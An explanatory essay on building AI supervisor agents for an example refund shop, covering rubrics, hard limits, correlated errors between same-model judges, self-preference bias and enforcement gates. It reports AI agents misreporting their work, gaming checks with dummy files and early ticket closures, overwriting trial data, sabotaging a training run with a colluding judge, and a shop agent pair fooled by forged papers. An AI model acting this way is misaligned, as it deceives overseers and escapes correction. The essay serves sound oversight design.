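A supervisor that runs on a language model usually gets its criteria as a rubric, a written list of separate questions with a description of what counts as a pass. By an anecdotal estimate in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), better rubrics alone brought roughly half of the gains in an automated judge's agreement score. Language models that write rubrics tend to add requirements that were never part of the task. They also write overlapping criteria, which penalize the same mistake several times. If a model writes the rubric and scores the work in the same step, it tailors the criteria to whatever the agent did. The rubric should therefore be based on the task alone and written before the judge sees any work.

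In the coffee machine example, the criteria overlap, so the delivery date alone fails two of them. A supervisor using a points system would deduct for it twice. The overlap does no harm if one failure is enough to hold the payment.

It helps to name the type of each failure. Cao and colleagues had their judge label each fault with a type, such as "claimed, not executed" or "missing required check", and point to the turn in the conversation where it happened. A finance manager would know what to look up from "delivery date contradicted by carrier", but not from a score of six out of ten. But a supervisor with a fixed list may overlook anything that isn't on it. Mittal and colleagues found six of their 23 types only after drawing up a first list and searching more posts, so the supervisor also needs a way to report a fault that has no name yet.

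The bigger choice is between weighted scores and hard limits. Suppose the supervisor gives 40 points for resolving the request, 20 for speed, 20 for courtesy and 20 for following the refund policy, and passes anything with 75 points or more. The coffee machine refund breaks the policy and passes with 80. A hard limit prevents this trade. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, writes it as

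valid success = S × 1[ν = 0]

where S is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and ν is the number of forbidden actions that took effect. The bracket equals 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden action cancels the success however well the rest went. Forbidden requests that the system rejected go into the log but don't count. That is fair for a benchmark, but a supervisor should take an interest in them, since a worker that keeps trying to make a forbidden payment may eventually find a way.

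Hard limits have a cost as well. If the supervisor wrongly fails a legitimate request on a given limit with probability e, and errors on different limits are independent, then with k limits it wrongly stops a share

1 − (1 − e)^k

of legitimate requests. With five limits and an error rate of 2% on each, that is 9.6%, or about 94 of the shop's 980 proper requests every day. It makes sense to reserve hard limits for facts that a program can look up, such as the amount, the date and the account, and to use scores for matters of degree such as courtesy.

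Separate criteria can also produce deadlock. Suppose the worker has to answer every customer within a day, the supervisor won't release a refund without a delivery record, and the carrier's system is down. The worker keeps resubmitting the refund and the supervisor keeps returning it, because each is correctly following its own criteria.

Cao and colleagues found a similar conflict in τ-bench. An agent correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered to book a new flight instead, which the customer accepted. One of the benchmark's checks required only that the old reservation stay unchanged, so the new booking would have passed, but another compared the entire database with the expected result and would have failed any booking. The agent got full marks only because the simulation ended before it could make the booking.

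The shop therefore needs to decide in advance which criterion takes priority. Hard limits should come before completion, so that a late refund is always preferable to a forbidden one. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that, when training agents, rules should determine which strategies are available rather than count as a penalty to weigh against the reward. If two checks conflict, the one written for the specific case can take priority over the general one, which would have settled the airline example. Conflicts between two hard limits should go to the finance manager. Putting hard limits first works less well when waiting itself does harm. If a customer asks the shop to stop a parcel before the van leaves, a supervisor that holds the request for an hour has in effect refused it.

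### What should the supervisor read?

Two supervisors with the same rubric can reach opposite verdicts if they read different evidence. The worker's own report is the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable. False accounts of what the agent had done were the fourth most common type of failure in Mittal and colleagues' collection, at 10.3%. After an agent had changed more than it should have, one of their survey participants made a habit of reading the code changes before accepting them, rather than relying on the agent's summary.

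A log of the worker's actions, with the results its tools returned, is much better. It lets the supervisor compare what the worker read, said and did with each other and with the policy. Cao and colleagues define most of their conditions by such comparisons. In one of their cases, an airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. GPT-5 received full marks because it had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. A supervisor would have needed the log to see that the note contradicted the profile.

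Records from outside the conversation are better still, provided the worker can't edit them. In the clinical trial scenario, a supervisor that opened the patient files after the agent finished would have found 55 eligible patients, but it would have needed the log to see the command that overwrote 25 of them. In the shop, the carrier's delivery record is better evidence than a note on the order if the worker can write such notes.

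It is less clear whether the supervisor should read the worker's reasoning. In the clinical trial, MiniMax's reasoning showed that it was about to change the results, but also included an excuse, the supposed data entry errors, that a lenient supervisor might accept. The shop could have the supervisor reach a verdict from the actions and records before reading the reasoning for anything it had missed. None of these studies tests whether that order helps.

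### What does a separate evaluator change?

Anthropic has published an engineer's account of building software with three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that tested it. The engineer separated the evaluator from the generator because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous, since it was also a language model, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

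Even so, the evaluator needed several rounds of revision. Early versions found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a person's, and rewrote the instructions.

Before each stage of the work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and then it and the evaluator revised the proposal until they agreed. Settling the criteria before there is any work to reject also makes deadlock less likely. For one stage, which included the level editor in a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would. It scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with its own minimum, so a program that looked good but didn't work would fail.

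Given the same one-sentence request for a game maker, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 produced one whose games didn't respond to any input. The three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) produced one with a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one comparison by the company that makes the model, and the improvement came partly from the planner, not just the evaluator. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the generator could already do reliably. It was still worth its cost on harder tasks. In a music program, for example, it found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

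So a second agent that asks the worker's question can be useful if it asks more strictly and looks at better evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes the design's aim as coherence and better output over long sessions. This kind of evaluator has fewer faults to find as workers improve, but an overseer's work may not shrink in the same way. Li and colleagues compared models from nine product families with their predecessors and found that the violation rate had fallen in five families and risen in four.

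A worker that gets feedback from a supervisor may also learn to meet the scoring criteria without serving their purpose. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection measured a customer support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed. In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the validation script checked only that a file existed, and agents created dummy files to pass it. The wording of criteria can also influence a worker more subtly. Anthropic's engineer gave the generator the same design criteria as the evaluator, and a phrase about "museum quality" made the generator's designs look more alike.

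The same could happen in the shop. If the supervisor sends refunds back to the worker with the comment "no photo of the damage", the worker may start attaching any photo it can find. Keeping the criteria secret would be a poor solution, because the worker needs to know the refund policy to do its job, and in Anthropic's experiment the criteria improved the first designs before the evaluator had given any feedback. The shop can share the policy without revealing how the supervisor verifies each point.

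The finance manager can also read a random sample of finished requests and check whether the shop owed the money in each case, which is what all the criteria are meant to establish. If all 20 improper refunds were getting through each day, a sample of 20 of the day's 1,000 requests would include at least one of them on about a third of days. A week of daily samples would have about a 94% chance of including at least one.

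## Can a supervisor catch the errors of a worker built on the same model?

A supervisor can compare the worker's actions with separate criteria and outside records, but a language model still has to read the records and apply the criteria. If the same model also runs the worker, both agents may misjudge the same request for the same reason. Anthropic has documented such a pair, a shopkeeper and its manager, in a small shop at its San Francisco office.

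### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a single agent run the shop with no manager above it. The agent, named Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

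The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), added a supervisor, a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared chat channel. In one message, Seymour required its approval for every financial decision and prohibited prices with a margin under 50%. Anthropic wanted Seymour to increase sales and also to stop the discounts and giveaways, so it was both a coordinator and an overseer.

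Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gives up an item's full price on each refund or credit. Seymour, the shop's chief executive, turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

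The approval rate is weaker evidence against Seymour than it looks, since a manager who receives mostly reasonable requests should approve most of them, and Anthropic doesn't report how many deserved approval. The refunds are stronger evidence. A minimum margin restricts prices but not refunds, so the leniency may have shifted to refunds.

The clearest mistake the two agents shared was failing to notice that a proposed contract was illegal. An employee had suggested agreeing to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds, then cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

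Anthropic says Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It gives more credit to procedures than to the manager. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but also more realistic. A separate agent for custom merchandise helped too, partly because its role was clearly distinct from Claudius's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025.

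Project Vend was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic also moved Claudius to newer models (Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5), rewrote its instructions and let it see what each item had cost, and the employees were getting tired of haggling. The shared model is a plausible explanation for Seymour's leniency, but nobody tested it by running the chief executive on a different model. Seymour's revenue targets could also explain some of the leniency, as could the fact that it heard about customers from Claudius.

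The Wall Street Journal tried the same arrangement in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes how journalists talked Claudius, which was then running the shop alone, into giving away nearly all its stock. Anthropic then brought in the newer version with Seymour in charge. This worked for a while. Seymour ended the free promotion, and Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged company papers, including notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour accepted the news, which made everything free again.

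Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents may have lost track of their instructions as the conversation outgrew the model's context window. The model also had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. Both agents believed the same forged document, and the supervisor learned of it from the worker it was meant to check. A different model might have believed it too. Seymour could give up its powers only because they depended on its own agreement, when the system could have enforced them. By June 2026, the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

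### Why average accuracy misleads

Two systems have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so one often fails to catch the other's. In the refund shop, the supervisor is only useful on the 20 requests a day that the worker gets wrong. If it misses 20% of those, the shop makes 4 improper payments and loses $600 a day. If it misses 60%, the shop makes 12 and loses $1,800.

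The supervisor's overall accuracy barely reflects the difference, because nothing is wrong with the other 980 requests:

| Supervisor | Improper payments let through | Proper requests stopped | Overall accuracy | Daily loss to improper payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | $3,000 |
| Misses 60% of the worker's errors | 12 | 0 | 98.8% | $1,800 |
| Misses 20% of the worker's errors and stops 2% of proper requests | 4 | about 20 | 97.6% | $600 |

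The least accurate of these supervisors saves the shop the most money. It also stops 20 proper requests a day, but the finance manager spends only an hour on them, at three minutes each.

Testing the supervisor only on improper refunds doesn't quite solve this. Suppose the shop writes 100 test requests for refunds it doesn't owe, and the worker refuses 80 and pays 20. The shop tries two supervisors, one unrelated to the worker and one built on the same model, and each misses 20 of the 100. The unrelated supervisor's misses are spread evenly, so 4 fall among the 20 requests the worker would pay. The related supervisor's misses cluster where the worker goes wrong, with 12 among those 20. Its other 8 misses do no harm because the worker refuses those requests anyway. Both supervisors have a 20% miss rate on the test, but the related one lets through three times as many improper payments.

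The same thing can be written as a formula. Let e be the error rate on the test, the same for worker and supervisor, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The chance that both get a given request wrong is e² + ρe(1 − e). Dividing by e, the chance that the worker gets it wrong, gives the share of the worker's errors that the supervisor misses:

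m = e + ρ(1 − e)

With e at 20%, m is 20% if ρ is 0, 60% if ρ is 0.5, and 100% if ρ is 1. A supervisor with a good test score can therefore be useless. The shop can measure m directly by giving the supervisor payments that the finance manager has already confirmed were improper and checking what share it approves.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

The obvious way to lower ρ is to run the supervisor on another company's model, but how much that helps depends on how different the two models are.

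*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

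Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Among the 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. In the larger collection, sharing a company had the larger effect, at 6.6 points compared with about 1.4 for accuracy. Using a supervisor from a different company than the worker therefore helps somewhat, but if both models are highly accurate, they may still agree on many of their errors.

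These figures don't give the supervisor's miss rate, since they only cover questions that both models got wrong. They also come from an easier situation than the shop's. When a question has three wrong options, a supervisor that works out its own answer can notice the worker's error even if both are wrong, because their answers may differ. A refund decision has only two options, paying or refusing, so if both agents get it wrong, their answers match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

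Forecasts allow a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked at the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. (These errors are distances from the outcome, so 0.77 can't stand in for ρ in the formula above.)

Taking a vote among more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one.

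### Do models go easy on their own work?

Besides sharing the worker's gaps in knowledge, a supervisor might be more lenient towards work that resembles its own. This leniency is hard to measure, since a model may score its own answers highly simply because they are better (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025). A fair test needs cases where the correct answers are known independently of the model doing the scoring.

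Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that had failed a criterion, and compared its rate on its own outputs with its rate on those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

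A judge can have a ratio of 20 and still catch most of its own errors, for example if it passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own. Self-preference varied a lot across judges and tasks. A few judges showed none on code, and on simple instructions such as "no commas" the effect was statistically clear for only two of the 12. A strong model's failures might also be subtler and fool any judge, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were for all the judges. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group but the easiest, where it fell to zero. Difficulty explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

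*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same pattern in questions about medical images. The models weren't told where each answer came from, and the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient in general. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself.

Judges are also lenient toward related models and models that make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from dozens of models. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as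 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model was better. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so progress may not fix this problem.

Another bias comes from the conversation itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails. Each action appeared either in a new conversation, as something to review, or in a conversation that presented it as the model's own earlier work. In one coding test, a model in a new conversation scored a working change above a failing one 99% of the time. This dropped to 92% when it rated the change one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply. In a test of code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files, the models were up to five times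 as likely to approve their own work.

Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor letting it reason at greater length made much difference. Developers often test a supervisor on code from another source, where the bias mostly disappears, so they can easily overlook it.

### What helps, and what does it cost?

The cheapest remedy is to give the supervisor the order, the policy and the proposed payment in a new conversation, without the worker's chat. According to Khullar and colleagues, this makes a model's bias towards its own earlier actions relatively easy to avoid. But the supervisor then has to process the record again, whereas a follow-up question in the worker's conversation can reuse earlier computation. A refund record is short, so the shop would hardly notice the extra cost. On a long project the cost is higher, and the supervisor loses background that it may need.

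The supervisor's context also has to stay separate from the worker's. Seymour had its own context from the start, but it and Claudius sometimes chatted all night, once about "eternal transcendence", and by the end each had read a great deal of the other's text. Even a fresh context doesn't remove a blind spot in the model itself. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study saw each output in a separate prompt, and many still favoured their own outputs.

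A different model family goes further. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with some models solving them and others checking the solutions. They measured what a checker adds as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when the checker came from the same model family, and largest when it came from a different one. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but no better at improving their own. One likely reason is that many newer models already check themselves as they work, so a second check by the same model finds few remaining errors. All the models tested were open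 models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

To use a supervisor from a different model family, the shop would have to send customer data to a second company, maintain another set of prompts, and measure m again whenever either company updates its model. The supervisor would also be less independent than the shop might expect, because rival companies' best models often fail on the same questions.

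Narrowing the supervisor's task can help if the narrow question is easier to check than to answer. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. A supervisor can easily check "Does the carrier's record show delivery within the last 30 days?" but not "Is this contract legal?", as the onion example showed. Splitting the work into small questions isn't enough by itself, though. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them together. A narrow supervisor also misses whatever falls outside its question, as does one with a fixed list of criteria.

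When a supervisor has to run on the same model as the worker, the approach with the best evidence is to have it follow a fixed procedure. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used one model both to do office tasks, such as producing reports and spreadsheets, and to check the results. The model attempted each task ten times. One checker then searched the source files for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts disagreed. Another checker, in a separate context, tried to disprove the points on which all ten agreed. The model then reviewed both sets of findings in a fresh context, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

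The average score rose from 47 by 6.2 points over a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 50 by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing the best attempt without correcting it gave gains of 4.4 and 4.1. A checker with the same files and tools but no procedure achieved only about half of that. So a model can catch a useful share of its own errors if it is forced to look for evidence, which fits what Anthropic saw when it made Claudius check its prices.

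The procedure worked much less well on errors that every attempt shared. In one set of professional tasks, when all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. The procedure beat the average attempt by 6.1 points where the attempts gave different answers, but by only 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that the procedure did not correct, the checker had confirmed a correct intermediate step, and the mistake came later.

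In the coffee machine refund from earlier, for example, a worker that takes the delivery date from the customer's message once may do so every time, and a supervisor that repeats the calculation from that date will agree with the worker. A procedure that requires the carrier's record catches the error the first time.

Procedures take time and computation. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, though their tasks were far longer than a refund. A procedure also covers only the failures its writer has thought of. They addressed this by letting the model write new checks after studying its past failures. Starting from an empty list, the model wrote checks that added 11 points to its score on one set of tasks it hadn't practised on. This method needed a grader who knew the right answers, which in the shop would be the finance manager.

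### Is the strongest model the best supervisor, even if it is related?

A company that already uses the best available model for its worker has to accept a weaker supervisor if it wants one built on a different model. The weaker supervisor may not understand the work well enough to find the mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, gives some support for this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best checkers, and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from a third company, couldn't identify the errors in their solutions. GPT-5 also had more trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so sharing a model was not the main obstacle in that test.

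Weak supervisors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. In the shop, these mistakes would be false blocks. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

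The shop can settle the question with its 100 test requests, 20 of which the worker gets wrong. Suppose a strong supervisor from the worker's own family misjudges 10 of the 100, and a weaker, unrelated one misjudges 30, spread evenly. The unrelated supervisor would then let through 6 of the worker's 20 wrong payments. If 8 of the strong supervisor's 10 errors fall among those 20, it lets through 8 and is the worse choice, even though it makes a third as many errors overall. If only 5 do, it is the better choice. The choice depends on how many of the worker's errors each supervisor lets through, which the shop can't learn from a leaderboard score or the company's name.

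The argument for using the strongest model as supervisor is best where checking takes as much ability as doing the work, as in advanced mathematics or novel research. It is much weaker for refunds. Several companies' models can read an order record and compare it with a policy, so the shop loses little ability by choosing a supervisor from another family. It could also use both supervisors and hold a payment if either flags it. If the strong one misses 8 of the worker's errors a day and the unrelated one misses 30% of those, only two or three improper payments a day get through, but the shop also has to handle the valid payments that either supervisor wrongly blocks.

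## What powers does a supervisor need to be more than a logger?

Suppose the shop has a good supervisor that recognises 16 of the 20 improper refunds each day. The shop keeps its money only if somebody stops those payments, which the supervisor may not have the power to do. On one view, a supervisor without real authority is just a logger, however good its judgement.

Halder (2026), in *Supervisor Agents Don't Exist Yet*, a blog post from May, includes authority in his definition of a supervisor. His supervisor is a separate process, with its own model, memory and instructions, that sits inside the worker's loop. When the worker proposes an action, the supervisor does one of four things before the action is carried out: let it through, "nudge" (refuse it but send back a correction so that the worker can plan again), "flag" (let it through but record it for a person to review), or block it.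 Halder contrasts this with observability tools, the dashboards and logs that show engineers what software is doing but don't decide what it may do.

The post offers a definition and an argument but no measurements, and its title looks too strong. The monitor on Anthropic's internal agent platform already meets Halder's condition about placement, though he also wants the supervisor to remember earlier sessions and work from a published list of known failures.

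The "flag" verdict is a problem for the shop because a flagged action still goes ahead. If the supervisor flagged all 16 of the improper refunds it recognised, the shop would still pay them, and the finance manager would receive a list. For payments, the shop needs a supervisor that can hold a refund until a person decides, which none of the four verdicts allows.

### The powers in order of strength

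| Power | In the refund shop | What must be true technically |
|---|---|---|
| See | Reads the proposed refund and the order record | The record comes from the shop's own systems, and the worker can't edit it |
| Comment | Tells the worker that the return window has closed | The message reaches the worker before it pays |
| Return for correction | Sends the refund back and asks for the delivery date | The payment can't go out without approval, and a resubmitted refund faces the same check |
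| Hold | Keeps the refund waiting for the finance manager | The system stores the proposal and doesn't release it when time runs out |
| Block | Refuses the refund | Every route to the money passes through the gate |
| Undo | Gets back a refund that has gone out | The shop can restore the earlier state, and somebody has permission to do so |
| Withdraw credentials | Cancels the worker's access to the payment system | The worker has credentials of its own, and the payment system checks them at every payment |
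| Stop the worker | Ends the worker's run | The control sits outside the worker and also reaches its queued actions |

A supervisor that can only see and comment is still a logger, because the worker can ignore a comment and the payment still goes out. If the supervisor can return a proposed refund to the worker, the refund isn't paid even if the worker ignores the message that comes with it. This works only if the worker can't pay anyone directly and can only propose payments, which another program then makes.

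A hold needs a rule for what happens if nobody approves or rejects the action. If held refunds go out automatically after 24 hours, they will go out without review while the finance manager is on holiday. The facts can also change while a refund waits (the customer may have got the money back through their bank), so the system should repeat the check before releasing the refund.

The power to undo is hard to place in this order. Unlike a block, it works on actions that have already happened, but it is less dependable because the shop may need the customer or a bank to cooperate. It also requires a new and dangerous permission. Reversing a refund means taking money from a customer, and a supervisor with that permission could take it from the wrong one. The shop would do better to leave reversals to the finance manager.

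Stopping a worker is easy to confuse with withdrawing its credentials. If the shop stops the program, another copy with the same key can keep making payments. If it cancels the key, the payments end, but the worker may keep running and try to finish its task some other way. A serious fault calls for both. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recommends having a clear way to stop an agent from the outside. But using either power also delays the 980 proper requests.

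### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

Suppose the supervisor sends the worker the message "Do not pay refund 4417". The message is added to the text that the worker's language model uses to pick its next action, which usually makes the payment less likely. But that text also includes the customer's pleas and the worker's earlier plan, and the message doesn't change anything in the payment system. If the model picks the payment tool anyway, the customer gets the money.

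A permission works at the tool instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks them outside the agent's code. According to AWS, the gateway refuses every call by default, and each policy allows one kind of call. In the example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only the user "John" may process refunds, and only up to $500. The gateway compares the user and the amount with the policy, then forwards the call or refuses it. If a customer persuades the agent to request a refund over the limit, the gateway still refuses the call.

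The plain-English requirement in the example allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy only permits amounts below $500, so the gateway would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500. A worker reading the requirement would probably have got this case right, but enforcement applies a rule consistently even where it was written incorrectly.

This policy, like the shop's own $200 limit, wouldn't stop the 20 improper refunds, so the gate must also depend on the supervisor's verdict. For example, the payment system could require a one-time approval that only the supervisor can issue, valid for one order, one amount and one card. Without those restrictions, the worker could get approval for $15 and pay $150. The worker could then no longer ignore the supervisor's verdict, though the supervisor could still misjudge a refund.

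The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. If the refund worker can also issue store credit, a gate on refunds may shift improper payouts to store credit, much as refunds rose at Anthropic's office shop when its AI manager restricted discounts.

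Somebody also controls the gate's settings. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished the right to give a command from the probability that anyone obeys it. Companies run by people often have a gap between the two. The paper argues that AI agents move this gap to whoever designs and configures them, rather than closing it. If a developer can switch off the approval requirement to clear a backlog, the developer has final control over refunds, and the finance manager may not know.

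### What is a late warning worth?

The value of a power depends largely on when the supervisor can use it:

harm prevented = chance of detection × chance of acting before the harm is final × harm

The harm to the shop is $3,000 a day. A supervisor that detects 16 of the 20 cases has a detection rate of 80%. If it holds each payment it flags before the money goes out, it always acts in time, and the shop saves 0.8 × 1 × $3,000 = $2,400 a day. If it only logs the same 16 cases, and the finance manager reads the log the next morning, when the shop can recover only a tenth of the money, the shop saves 0.8 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $240 a day.

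| Supervisor | Improper refunds detected | Share stopped or recovered | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge at a gate | 16 of 20 | All | $2,400 |
| Good judge, log read next morning | 16 of 20 | A tenth | $240 |
| Perfect judge, log read next morning | 20 of 20 | A tenth | $300 |
| Poor judge at a gate | 2 of 20 | All | $300 |

Even with perfect detection, the log saves $300, the same as a gate that catches only two bad refunds a day. If a company reads its supervisor's findings the next day, spending months on accuracy will help less than acting on the findings sooner.

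The log's poor result comes from the delay, though. Suppose requests arrive evenly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the shop sends the day's refunds to the bank in one batch at 6. The supervisor can only list doubtful refunds, and the finance manager reviews the list at 5 and cancels the bad ones. She misses only the refunds that come in during the last hour, so the shop saves eight ninths of $2,400, or about $2,133 a day. The supervisor has no authority, but it still prevents most of the harm because someone with authority reads its list before the money leaves.

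Someone must have the power to stop a worker's action and use it in time, but it doesn't have to be the supervisor. If the action takes effect within a second, however, no person is fast enough, so the software must be able to stop it.

### When a supervisor has the power but doesn't use it

Economists had studied the difference between holding authority and exercising it long before AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one to a boss, who can always overrule the recommendation. If the boss has informed herself, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If she hasn't, her best choice is to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because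 a project picked blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where E is the chance that the boss is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is, α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority. The boss signs, but the subordinate has decided.

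Suppose the shop has no supervisor and requires the finance manager to approve all 1,000 refunds. She has three hours a day for this, enough to check 60 requests at three minutes each, so E is 6%. Although she has formal authority over every refund, she has real authority over only the 60 she checks, which will include one or two of the 20 improper ones. If a supervisor instead holds 36 refunds for her, 16 of them improper, she can check them all in under two hours. Her approval is then required for far fewer refunds, but she has real authority over 16 of the 20 improper ones.

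Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets projects start without approval but can reverse them later at a cost. She will let any loss smaller than that cost stand, even when she knows about it. The finance manager who reads the log the next morning is in the same position. She can expect to recover $15 from an improper refund of $150, so she should let it go if chasing it takes more than $15 of her time. Subtracting the cost of her time may reduce the $240 to nothing.

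Their main argument for giving up authority applies less well to AI workers. A human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a company may gain by letting him decide. An AI refund worker presumably doesn't search the order records less carefully because a supervisor blocked its last payment. If so, the shop can keep formal authority over an AI worker without the usual loss of effort.

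US bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as approving loans and valuing assets. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get changes made. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

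This is a good checklist for a supervisor agent, because one that lacks any item on it is not much use. An overseer with a perfect gate will still approve bad refunds if its developers tuned it to close requests, or if it runs on the worker's model and makes the same mistakes. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Giving that judge more authority wouldn't have fixed this. Software supervisors need support from above too, because otherwise a head of sales who finds their holds inconvenient can have the gate removed after a bad week.

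The 2011 guidance also warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. Similarly, the shop's customers will complain when the supervisor wrongly holds a refund, but not when they receive $150 they weren't owed. If the shop judges its supervisor by complaints, it will hear almost entirely about false blocks and so weaken the gate.

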